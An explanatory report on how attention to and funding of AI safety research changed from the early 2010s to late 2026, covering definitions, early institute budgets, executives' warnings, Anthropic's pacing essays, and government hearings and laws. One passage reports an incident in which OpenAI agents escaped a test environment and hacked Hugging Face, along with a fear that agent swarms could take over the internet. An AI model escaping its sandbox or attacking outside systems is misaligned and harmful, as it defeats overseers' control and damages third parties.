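# How the visibility and funding of AI safety research have changed over time

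## What is being measured, and where the field stood before 2015

AI safety research aims to stop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing severe harm. Some of it is technical work on how to build systems that do what their makers intend, and how to test whether they will. The rest is policy and governance work, such as working out what a government should require before a company releases a powerful model. In the early 2010s a few dozen people did this research, most of them at or around two small institutes. As of late 2026, company leaders, governments and most of the public discuss the dangers, and philanthropic funding is on track to reach well over a billion dollars a year.

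Much of the early worry concerned existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. (A war that killed a billion people might not qualify, terrible as it would be, if the survivors could rebuild.)

Both the visibility of the subject and the resources devoted to it have grown since then. Visibility is how much leaders, governments, the press and the public notice and discuss the subject. Resources are the money and people that go into it. The practical reason to track both is to judge whether one more dollar or researcher still does much good. That depends partly on neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem already receives relative to its size. The marginal value of money or labour is the good that one more unit does, given the resources already committed, and it can differ a great deal from the average. If ten researchers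 have already taken the ten most promising projects, the eleventh gets a less promising one. The good a contribution does also depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant, hire or campaign. If a donor pays for a project that somebody else would have funded a month later, the donation only gets the project funded a month sooner.

### Where the boundary runs

Measuring any of these quantities requires deciding what counts as AI safety research, and there is no agreed definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which tracks research publications, points out that the subject has no authoritative journal and no widely accepted standard for what it includes.

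The number of AI safety papers depends on how safety research is defined. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to sort the papers accepted in 2026 by two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML. Based on titles and abstracts, the model classified 999 as safety papers. Papers on factual accuracy, general reliability and fairness went into other classes, so a broader definition would give a higher number. Counting only papers with a confirmed link to an organisation or funder on a list of those active in AI safety gives a far lower number. A full-text search of 954 of the 999 papers found 150 with such a link. This is a minimum, because the search missed roughly a tenth of affiliations. An institutional link is also only a rough indicator of subject matter, since a university group without one may well study catastrophic risk.

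Funding totals also depend on what is counted. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) forecast spending of $10.5 million for 2017, counting only organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. The forecast excluded near-term AI policy and potentially relevant mainstream computer science on verifying and controlling software. The same post mentions a newly announced $27 million centre at the MIT Media Lab, whose plans were still unspecified and whose funding was more than two and a half times the forecast for the whole field. A total that included the filters companies run on chatbot output, or the security products they sell to business customers, would reflect the size of the AI industry more than concern about catastrophe.

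ETO deliberately uses a broad definition of AI safety: research to ensure that AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects". This includes work on robustness to unusual inputs, explainability and bias, but tends to exclude public policy. Under this definition, ETO's *AI safety* data page lists 11,829 English-language articles with an American author for 2019 to 2024, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) applied a narrow definition to ten conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,182 safety papers. The difference in definition explains only part of that gap, because ten conferences are a much smaller pool than all published articles.

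Researchers disagree about which work to count as AI safety. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), AI safety began with philosophers who worried about existential risk, while the study of present harms such as discrimination developed separately as AI ethics. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the two should be merged because any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems is safety research. Silva and Oduro criticize the narrow definition more sharply, arguing that it amounts to a judgment about whose harm counts as catastrophe. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers they examined mention race.

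The narrow count is still more useful for judging how neglected catastrophic risk is. Including work on biased credit scoring would make it look as if more people work on the problem of losing control of an AI system than actually do. But the narrow count misses work that people do for other reasons and that turns out to help.

### Attention, money and progress

Visibility can rise with almost no spending and no increase in the field's funding. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, cut back its own outreach, but public outreach about its concerns "massively increased", mostly through the efforts of others, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). MIRI's donations that year were slightly below those of 2013, which had included a one-off gift of about $525,000. Coefficient Giving's 2016 essay on the philanthropic opportunity, *Potential Risks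 from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also called the cause highly neglected in important respects "despite recent media attention". Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

Spending is a better guide to effort than headlines, but it can also mislead. AI Impacts put the cost of a safety researcher at an AI company at very roughly $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. If a lightly funded researcher leaves a nonprofit for such a company, measured spending on that person rises about tenfold, but the number of people working on the problem stays the same.

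Progress on AI safety is separate from visibility and funding. MIRI released 14 technical papers and reports in 2014, up from 10 in 2013, but nobody can tell from such counts whether future AI systems will be any less dangerous.

Attention to AI safety can also rise while safety's share of AI work falls. Suppose the number of safety researchers doubles from 100 to 200 while the number of people building AI goes from 10,000 to 40,000. There is more safety work to write about, but the number of safety researchers relative to builders has halved, from 1% to 0.5%. This is likely whenever a striking new product prompts both worry and investment, because a journalist can write about the danger the same afternoon and a company can order more computers within weeks, while a new safety researcher may take years to train. In April 2024, when safety research was a regular topic of policy debate, Semafor's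 *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported that it made up just 2% of AI research, even by ETO's broad definition.

In the conference data, safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Of those safety papers, 5 of 9 were linked to a tracked organisation or funder in 2019, compared with 150 of 954 (about 16%) in 2026. The dedicated groups published thirty times as much, but their share fell because so many other researchers had taken up the subject. That decline is good news for the problem, though a decline relative to the people building AI would not be.

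### Two institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. It changed its name in 2013, according to its *Transparency and Financials* page. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper containing a now-famous thought experiment, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips. He set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford in 2005. Most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe" until quite recently, the AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

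Interview notes from February 2011 show how small the field was. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned staff of the Singularity Institute about their work and finances. The notes (Karnofsky, 2011) list four full-time employees, with salaries from $36,000 to $80,000, and expenses of around $500,000 a year. The institute's income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. When Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would let the institute do substantially more, the staff said they had no immediate plans for more funding, although a team to build a safe AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky agreed that unsafe AI was an existential risk but doubted that the institute had the right people or approach.

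AI safety research was extremely neglected at the time, but its main organisation had no ready use for more money. Extra funding is more likely to do a lot of good in a neglected field, but someone also needs a good project to spend it on.

Three years later, the sums were larger but still tiny. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an initial look at the cause from August 2015, collected the available budget figures. Three other organisations on its list were too new to have any.

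| Organisation | Period | Amount | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | 2009 | $631,794 | Gross receipts | Karnofsky |
| Singularity Institute | Early 2011 | About $500,000 a year | Expenses | Karnofsky |
| FHI | 2013 | About £700,000 | Annual budget | Open Philanthropy |
| MIRI | 2014 | $1,237,557 | Contributions raised | MIRI |
| FHI and MIRI together | 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending on AI safety | AI Impacts |

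The last row is less than the sum of the two above it (£700,000 was then a little over $1 million). AI Impacts counted money when the institutes spent it, and for those that also worked on other subjects, such as FHI, it tried to count only the AI portion. Researchers were in shorter supply than money. MIRI, for example, had one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by March 2015.

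### Puerto Rico, the open letter and the Musk gift

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argues that AI might pass quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and that a very capable system with a badly specified goal could seize resources people need to live. That year the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk voiced similar worries in the press. Two new organisations, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Boston, also raised them.

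From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in San Juan. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes a programme covering jobs, law and the timing of human-level AI, with one session on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. The organisers kept the media out. The meeting differed from earlier ones in who came. All three founders of the AI company DeepMind sat on its scientific committee, along with Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell.

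An open letter followed on 11 January. As Galef (2015) summarised it in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, the argument was that rapid progress made it timely to study how to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 early signatories among AI scientists and safety researchers. It is hard to say how much they were endorsing, because loss of control was one item among many in the accompanying research agenda, and Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the signatories saw themselves as backing work on it. This is another case of the boundary problem, since a signature for "robust" AI could mean fear of extinction or an interest in better engineering.

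Within days Musk, who had spoken at the conference, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, nearly six times what FHI and MIRI together had spent on AI safety in 2014. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), the grant announcement, quotes him giving the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." But Musk had voiced the concern publicly the year before, so the letter may have influenced when he gave the money more than whether he gave it.

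About 300 teams applied to the Future of Life Institute, asking for nearly $100 million. Musk's gift provided $6 million for the first round, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. In July 2015 the institute announced 37 grants worth about $7 million and kept $4 million of Musk's gift for later. But *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the institute's page on the finished programme, lists the first round at $6.5 million.

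Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) is an early example of a funder in this field working out what its money would add. Staff first read the applications and concluded that $6 million would leave promising ones unfunded. Musk also required the institute to pay out his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. One-year projects would leave money unspent in the later years, so the institute could hardly fund short projects and still spend the full sum. Open Philanthropy's extra money got around this problem. Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that this grant round would otherwise have paid for the additional projects, but fairly likely that some of them would have found money elsewhere. It also found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's polling of reviewers had implied, which is a reason not to read the $100 million in requests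 as $100 million of good opportunities. The biggest risk it named was that the research might not turn out to be useful.

Individual awards show how much a grant could fund at the time. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that $49,310 from the round and $8,700 from FHI would together fund one part-time researcher until September 2016. According to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), a joint grant of £1 million to FHI and CSER was enough for FHI to become the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI.

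### The evidence and its weak points

Grants grew many times over after 2015, and several kinds of evidence help track that growth and the rise in attention. Public statements by company leaders and scientists are easy to date, but they are also easy to make, and some speakers have products to sell. Government records show which hearings took place and which institutes opened, but budgets seldom separate safety from other AI spending. Surveys include people who don't make public statements, but the results depend on the wording of the questions and on who responds. News and search data can date a jump in attention to a particular week but don't establish its cause. Grant records give exact dollar amounts, but they miss private gifts and often list the award date, months or years before the money is spent. Company spending may be the largest sum, but outsiders depend on what each company chooses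 to disclose and to classify as safety. Counts of people and papers depend on the list or classifier used; the *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), for instance, counts technical staff at 70 organisations and so omits anyone who works elsewhere. Funders' and donors' own accounts most directly address the practical question of what an additional dollar would do, but funders and donors have a stake in the answer.

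## Public statements by AI company leaders and prominent scientists

Some of the people building advanced AI warned about it as early as 2011, before any of them had a popular product. For years, most of their colleagues ignored or mocked their warnings. By September 2026, the heads of three rival companies had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, and critics were asking whether they meant it.

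### Warnings and dismissals, 2011 to 2015

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In an interview the next year with LessWrong, a discussion site popular with MIRI's supporters, he named AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* calls him very candid about the dangers. He also gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. Legg told TIME that many people at the time found the subject "completely bonkers", so he used to raise it just to see how they reacted.

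Warnings about AI reached a wider audience in 2014. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a best-seller, and in August Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he said at MIT that AI was probably the biggest existential threat. In December Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for newcomers, also quotes Bill Gates, who said he was "in the camp that is concerned", and Stuart Russell, who warned of "species-ending problems".

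In February 2015, Sam Altman ran the startup investor Y Combinator and had no AI company yet. In a blog post that month, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. In a second post, he asked governments to regulate the technology. That June, he told a conference that AI would probably destroy the world, though there would be "great companies" before then. According to Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, he also said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety.

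Critics have accused OpenAI's founders of acting against their own warnings since the company began. Altman and Musk announced it in December 2015, with themselves as co-chairs and a promise to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible. Within days, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) attacked the plan with a parable in which well-meaning people, worried that one country might monopolise atomic weapons, send every household instructions for building a bomb. It argued that if the danger is a badly built system destroying everything, giving more people the means to build one makes things worse.

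Many researchers thought there was nothing to warn about. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. His comparison is mostly a claim about timing, since Mars could become overpopulated one day but nobody has landed there yet.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, denied that the danger existed. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to dominate one another because evolution gave social animals that drive, and that a machine could be highly intelligent without it. But the danger Bostrom described requires only a badly specified goal. Bostrom and LeCun therefore disagree about whether engineers can reliably give a very capable system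 safe goals.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) that he expected no human-level AI before 2070 and that governments would use AI to terrorise people. Asked why he did the research anyway, he answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

### The three events of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award in computing with Hinton and LeCun. Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, the maker of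 the Claude models, did not sign. No company paused, and Musk launched xAI, a rival to OpenAI, that year.

Hinton's change of mind became public on 1 May, when the New York Times reported that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed this. The change is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch, since he was 75, had just given up his position at a leading company and had spent his career on the technology he was now warning about. He became worried because his forecast changed, which fits the reading of Ng's remark as a claim about timing. People who put off worrying about a distant problem should start once it seems closer.

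On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." This time Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed, as did Legg, Hinton and Bengio. CAIS kept the text short so that people who disagreed about remedies could still sign. It also wanted each signatory to learn how many others were worried.

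Within ten weeks, the same three chief executives declined to support a pause and then agreed that their industry might cause human extinction. These positions are consistent, since someone can take a risk seriously and think a six-month pause would do nothing about it. But unlike a pause, which would have delayed each company by half a year, declaring a "global priority" committed them to nothing.

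Ng and LeCun did not change their minds. In October 2023 Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to win laws that would hurt open-source competitors, who let anyone download their models. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to shape regulation in their companies' favor.

### From extinction to pacing, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised another statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did people from far outside the field, including Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies again did not sign.

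Amodei published several long essays in 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology*, released in January, ran to about 20,000 words. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. By then, predictions of disaster from AI chief executives were already familiar. In June, Amodei addressed lawmakers in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a day to say hello.

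In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the companies that train the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, so that the world would have the option of slowing down later. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated this request by presenting it as a demand to slow down.

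Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models because progress had sped up drastically since roughly that summer. He also cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that a more capable swarm of such agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together, and the United States to seek coordination with China.

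Within hours of Dario Amodei's call to slow down, Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Altman promised that OpenAI would accept independent evaluators too (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk wrote only that Amodei was right.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which was aimed only at Anthropic. Its signatories accuse the company of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. They say Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories six days after publication.

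Amodei signed CAIS's statement in 2023, but three years later the same nonprofit was collecting signatures against him. The signatories included Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that they also included accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, among them Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement under the name Beff Jezos. Verdon is unlikely to have signed because he wants slower progress, so the list is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of a shared fear of AI. Still, the complaint would have made little sense in 2015, when critics of AI warnings mostly said the danger was imaginary.

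### Leaders who changed their tone

Opinion among leaders has not moved in one direction. Altman wanted regulation in 2015 and again in 2023, but in May 2025 he told US senators that requiring government approval to release a model would be "disastrous" for America's lead. By November 2026 he was urging more caution and describing competition between AI companies as a "race dynamic in the fog of war", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). LeCun told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Jensen Huang, CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI.

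Amodei's tone depends on the audience. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. A year later, television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, who posts as So8res (2026), complains that Amodei changed the subject and that the closest he came to an answer was saying the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". His estimate may have fallen, though he had just written that the risks demanded more caution than before, or he may not consider 25% high. Either way, someone who saw only the interview would get a milder impression of the risk than someone who read his essays.

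### Do they mean it?

Sincerity hardly matters for measuring visibility, because an insincere warning from a famous executive gets as much notice as a sincere one. It matters a good deal for the value of outside funding, because company leaders who believe their own warnings have a reason to fund safety research themselves and accept limits on what they build, while those who don't can't be counted on to do either.

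One argument for the leaders' sincerity is that several gave warnings before they had anything to gain. Altman wrote his blog post more than nine months before OpenAI existed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI risk to 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Legg had already started DeepMind when he spoke to LessWrong, but it had nothing to sell, and talk of doom was more likely to embarrass a young company than to help it.

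Sam Altman's worry about AI and his ambition to build it seem to have arisen together, so the dates do not settle whether the worry was sincere. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The email was private until it came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which suggests the fear was real. But Altman was also proposing a project to a rich man who shared that fear.

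Scientists with nothing to sell, most clearly Hinton but also the professors Bengio and Russell, have given much the same warnings as the executives. Their agreement doesn't prove that any given executive is sincere, but it does mean that marketing departments didn't just make the warnings up.

Some people suspect that AI executives' warnings are marketing, because an executive who warns that a product might end the world is also telling customers and investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. A reputation for caution is also worth money. At Anthropic's stock market launch on 19 November, the day it completed a record share sale of $81.3 billion, Amodei said that an "obsession with safety" was in the company's DNA. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) objects to this use of safety as a brand.

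In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the charge that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position, and sees him as someone who feels obliged to describe what is coming. That is a judgement of character, and a reader who distrusts Amodei has no reason to share it. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale is somewhat better evidence. In it, the company told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" and that its own safeguards might fail. Companies are legally liable if they mislead investors, so lawyers check every line. But listing a risk also protects a company from being sued over it later, and prospectuses include many dangers that executives don't worry about. The passage shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the risk worth disclosing.

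Ng and LeCun suspected an attempt to shape regulation. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. The argument is that large companies can afford to comply with strict rules, while startups and volunteer groups can't. One reply is that some of the rules Anthropic supports mainly affect companies like itself. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

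In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices leaked to the press. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that lawmakers had asked what the company's proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unpersuaded, arguing that people treat a circulated bill as a request. A month later, Amodei wrote that any federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states are free to exceed.

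CAIS likewise accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Some critics accuse it of nearly the opposite, exaggerating danger to get strict laws passed. Both accusations could be true only if Anthropic wanted one mild national law in place of many stricter local ones. The leaked draft looks more like that than like an attempt to burden competitors with rules.

AI company leaders may be sincere in their warnings even though they are building the technology. Roger Dearnaley explained why in a LessWrong comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stops and a rival takes its place, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points. Somebody who believed those numbers would be very frightened but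 would still keep building.

This calculation depends on the gap between 80 and 60, which nobody can measure and every company has a motive to overestimate. It also assumes that Anthropic's presence does not make the race faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but he thinks setting a good example outweighs this because companies copy one another's safety practices to compete for staff. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that running both races at once is a bad tradeoff if even the best company's practices are badly inadequate. Soares says he does not know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology in order to build it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice.

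### What the warnings cost

Economists call a statement a cheap signal when an insincere speaker could make it as easily as a sincere one. A costly signal requires a sacrifice that an insincere speaker would probably not make. In a hypothetical example, a leader seems equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 95% of sincere leaders and 80% of insincere ones would post a message of agreement, seeing the message raises the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 54%. If 40% of sincere leaders but only 5% of insincere ones would take some expensive step, seeing that step raises the probability to 89%.

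The messages of September 2026 carried little risk for the people who sent them, a point Grech (2026) makes in *Dario Is Right* about Musk's three words of support. Two days after they appeared, President Trump dismissed the case for pacing as a "sick conspiracy", and by Grech's account neither Musk nor Altman had defended it three days later. Musk's record is mixed, since he put $10 million behind his early warnings but signed the 2023 pause letter in the year he launched xAI. The employees who signed in July probably risked little too, since some of their bosses had also signed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Even a low-risk statement can do that, because a company that would slow down only if others did needs to know that the others are willing.

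Under the safety policy it adopted in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company's argument that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. The argument may well be correct, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023 too. A company doesn't have to act on a promise to pause until the condition arises, and Anthropic withdrew this one as competition was making it harder to keep.

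Nine months later, Anthropic did delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. Amodei wrote in the essay that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

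In a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, the six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so when pretraining starts in January, Anthropic can use whatever its researchers have learned since November.

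The group expects another of Amodei's measures to have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model for research on making AI more capable. The forecasters predict that if it did this throughout the period of rapid automation, full automation of AI research would come about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and the forecasters openly favour a much longer slowdown.

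Amodei's "very substantial" is compatible with the forecasters' 2 to 3 days because he was describing a sacrifice by the company and they were estimating a benefit to everyone else. A company that delays a product can lose revenue even if its customers buy from a competitor instead. Only the sacrifice bears on sincerity, and delaying a flagship product by six weeks could cost Anthropic a lot of money. But a few days would do almost nothing to reduce danger.

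It is also uncertain whether Anthropic sacrificed anything. Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers on to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't yet tell. A third commenter, Jacob Young, thought a fake delay would bring out a whistleblower. That is plausible, but Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion in total, according to NPR, which could discourage them from speaking out. The outside evaluators now starting work inside the company might be able to check. But Anthropic dropped its commitment in February, so it alone decides when a delay begins and how long it lasts.

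## Government records: hearings, summits, institutes and budgets

Since 2023, governments have held many hearings and summits on AI and set up new bodies to test it, but they have passed very few laws about catastrophic risk. Such a law could specify when a company must pause, instead of leaving the decision to the company. Governments have also started paying for safety research. The amounts are easy to misread because officials often announce several years of spending as one sum.

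### Hearings, mentions and laws

Five witnesses testified at US congressional hearings on AI in 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics. There were 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and 102 in 2025. One hearing can add several witnesses to these totals. The share of witnesses from companies rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017 and 2018 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while the share from government fell from 35% to 10%.

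Stanford HAI also sorts the witnesses by subject. From 2017 to 2025, general AI governance drew 113 witnesses and national security and defense drew 74, compared with 39 for finance and economic policy and 18 for health. None of the 12 subjects is catastrophic risk or loss of control. Testimony about extinction is presumably counted in the two largest groups, along with testimony about many other things, so these figures don't show whether Congress has heard more of it.

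Mentions of AI in legislatures are an even less specific measure of attention to safety. In the previous year's edition of the index, Stanford HAI counted them in the proceedings of 75 countries and found that they rose 21.3% from 2023 to 2024, and ninefold from 2016. The count would include any mention of AI, whether a member was warning of extinction or asking for more AI in hospitals.

Counts of laws have the same problem, and some of the laws counted have opposing aims. The G20 countries had no AI laws on record in 2016 and passed 11 in 2025. US states passed fewer than 10 in 2020 and 150 in 2025, counting only laws whose text contains the words "artificial intelligence". Many of the prominent laws deal with harms that people already suffer. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and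 a Utah law requires mental health chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits the state's power to restrict computing, counts the same as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents.

Federal regulations on AI rose from 1 in 2016 to 58 in 2025, but this increase did not mean tighter control of AI. In 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety and told agencies to remove obstacles to the industry.

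### Lawmakers who name extinction

ControlAI, a nonprofit campaigning for governments to prohibit superintelligence, keeps the best-known count focused on the gravest AI risks, a public tally of British lawmakers who support its statement. Signatories recognise that AI poses an extinction risk, call superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and ask for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

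ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament in December 2024. A year later, more than 100 lawmakers had backed its call for regulations on advanced AI (Friedman, 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*). *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment that recommends further funding for the group, reports that about three full-time advisers had brought the number to 125 after sixteen months. In August 2026, the group's own site still gave the number as "over 125" (ControlAI, *Superintelligent AI*). A little under a tenth of the roughly 1,400 members of the two houses have signed.

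The share is about the same in Canada. Ishual (2026), the head of ControlAI's Canadian work, reports over 40 public supporters among about 430 parliamentarians in the retrospective *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*. Ishual had briefed more than 135 of the parliamentarians for at least half an hour each. Most of those briefed have therefore not declared their support publicly, although the Canadian statement became public only in June.

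These tallies depend on how hard ControlAI works as well as on what politicians think. A lawmaker who already feared AI in 2023 would not be counted until someone offered them a statement to sign. Supporters may also want different things. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the British campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success for her would include serious investment in British AI as well as official recognition of the threat.

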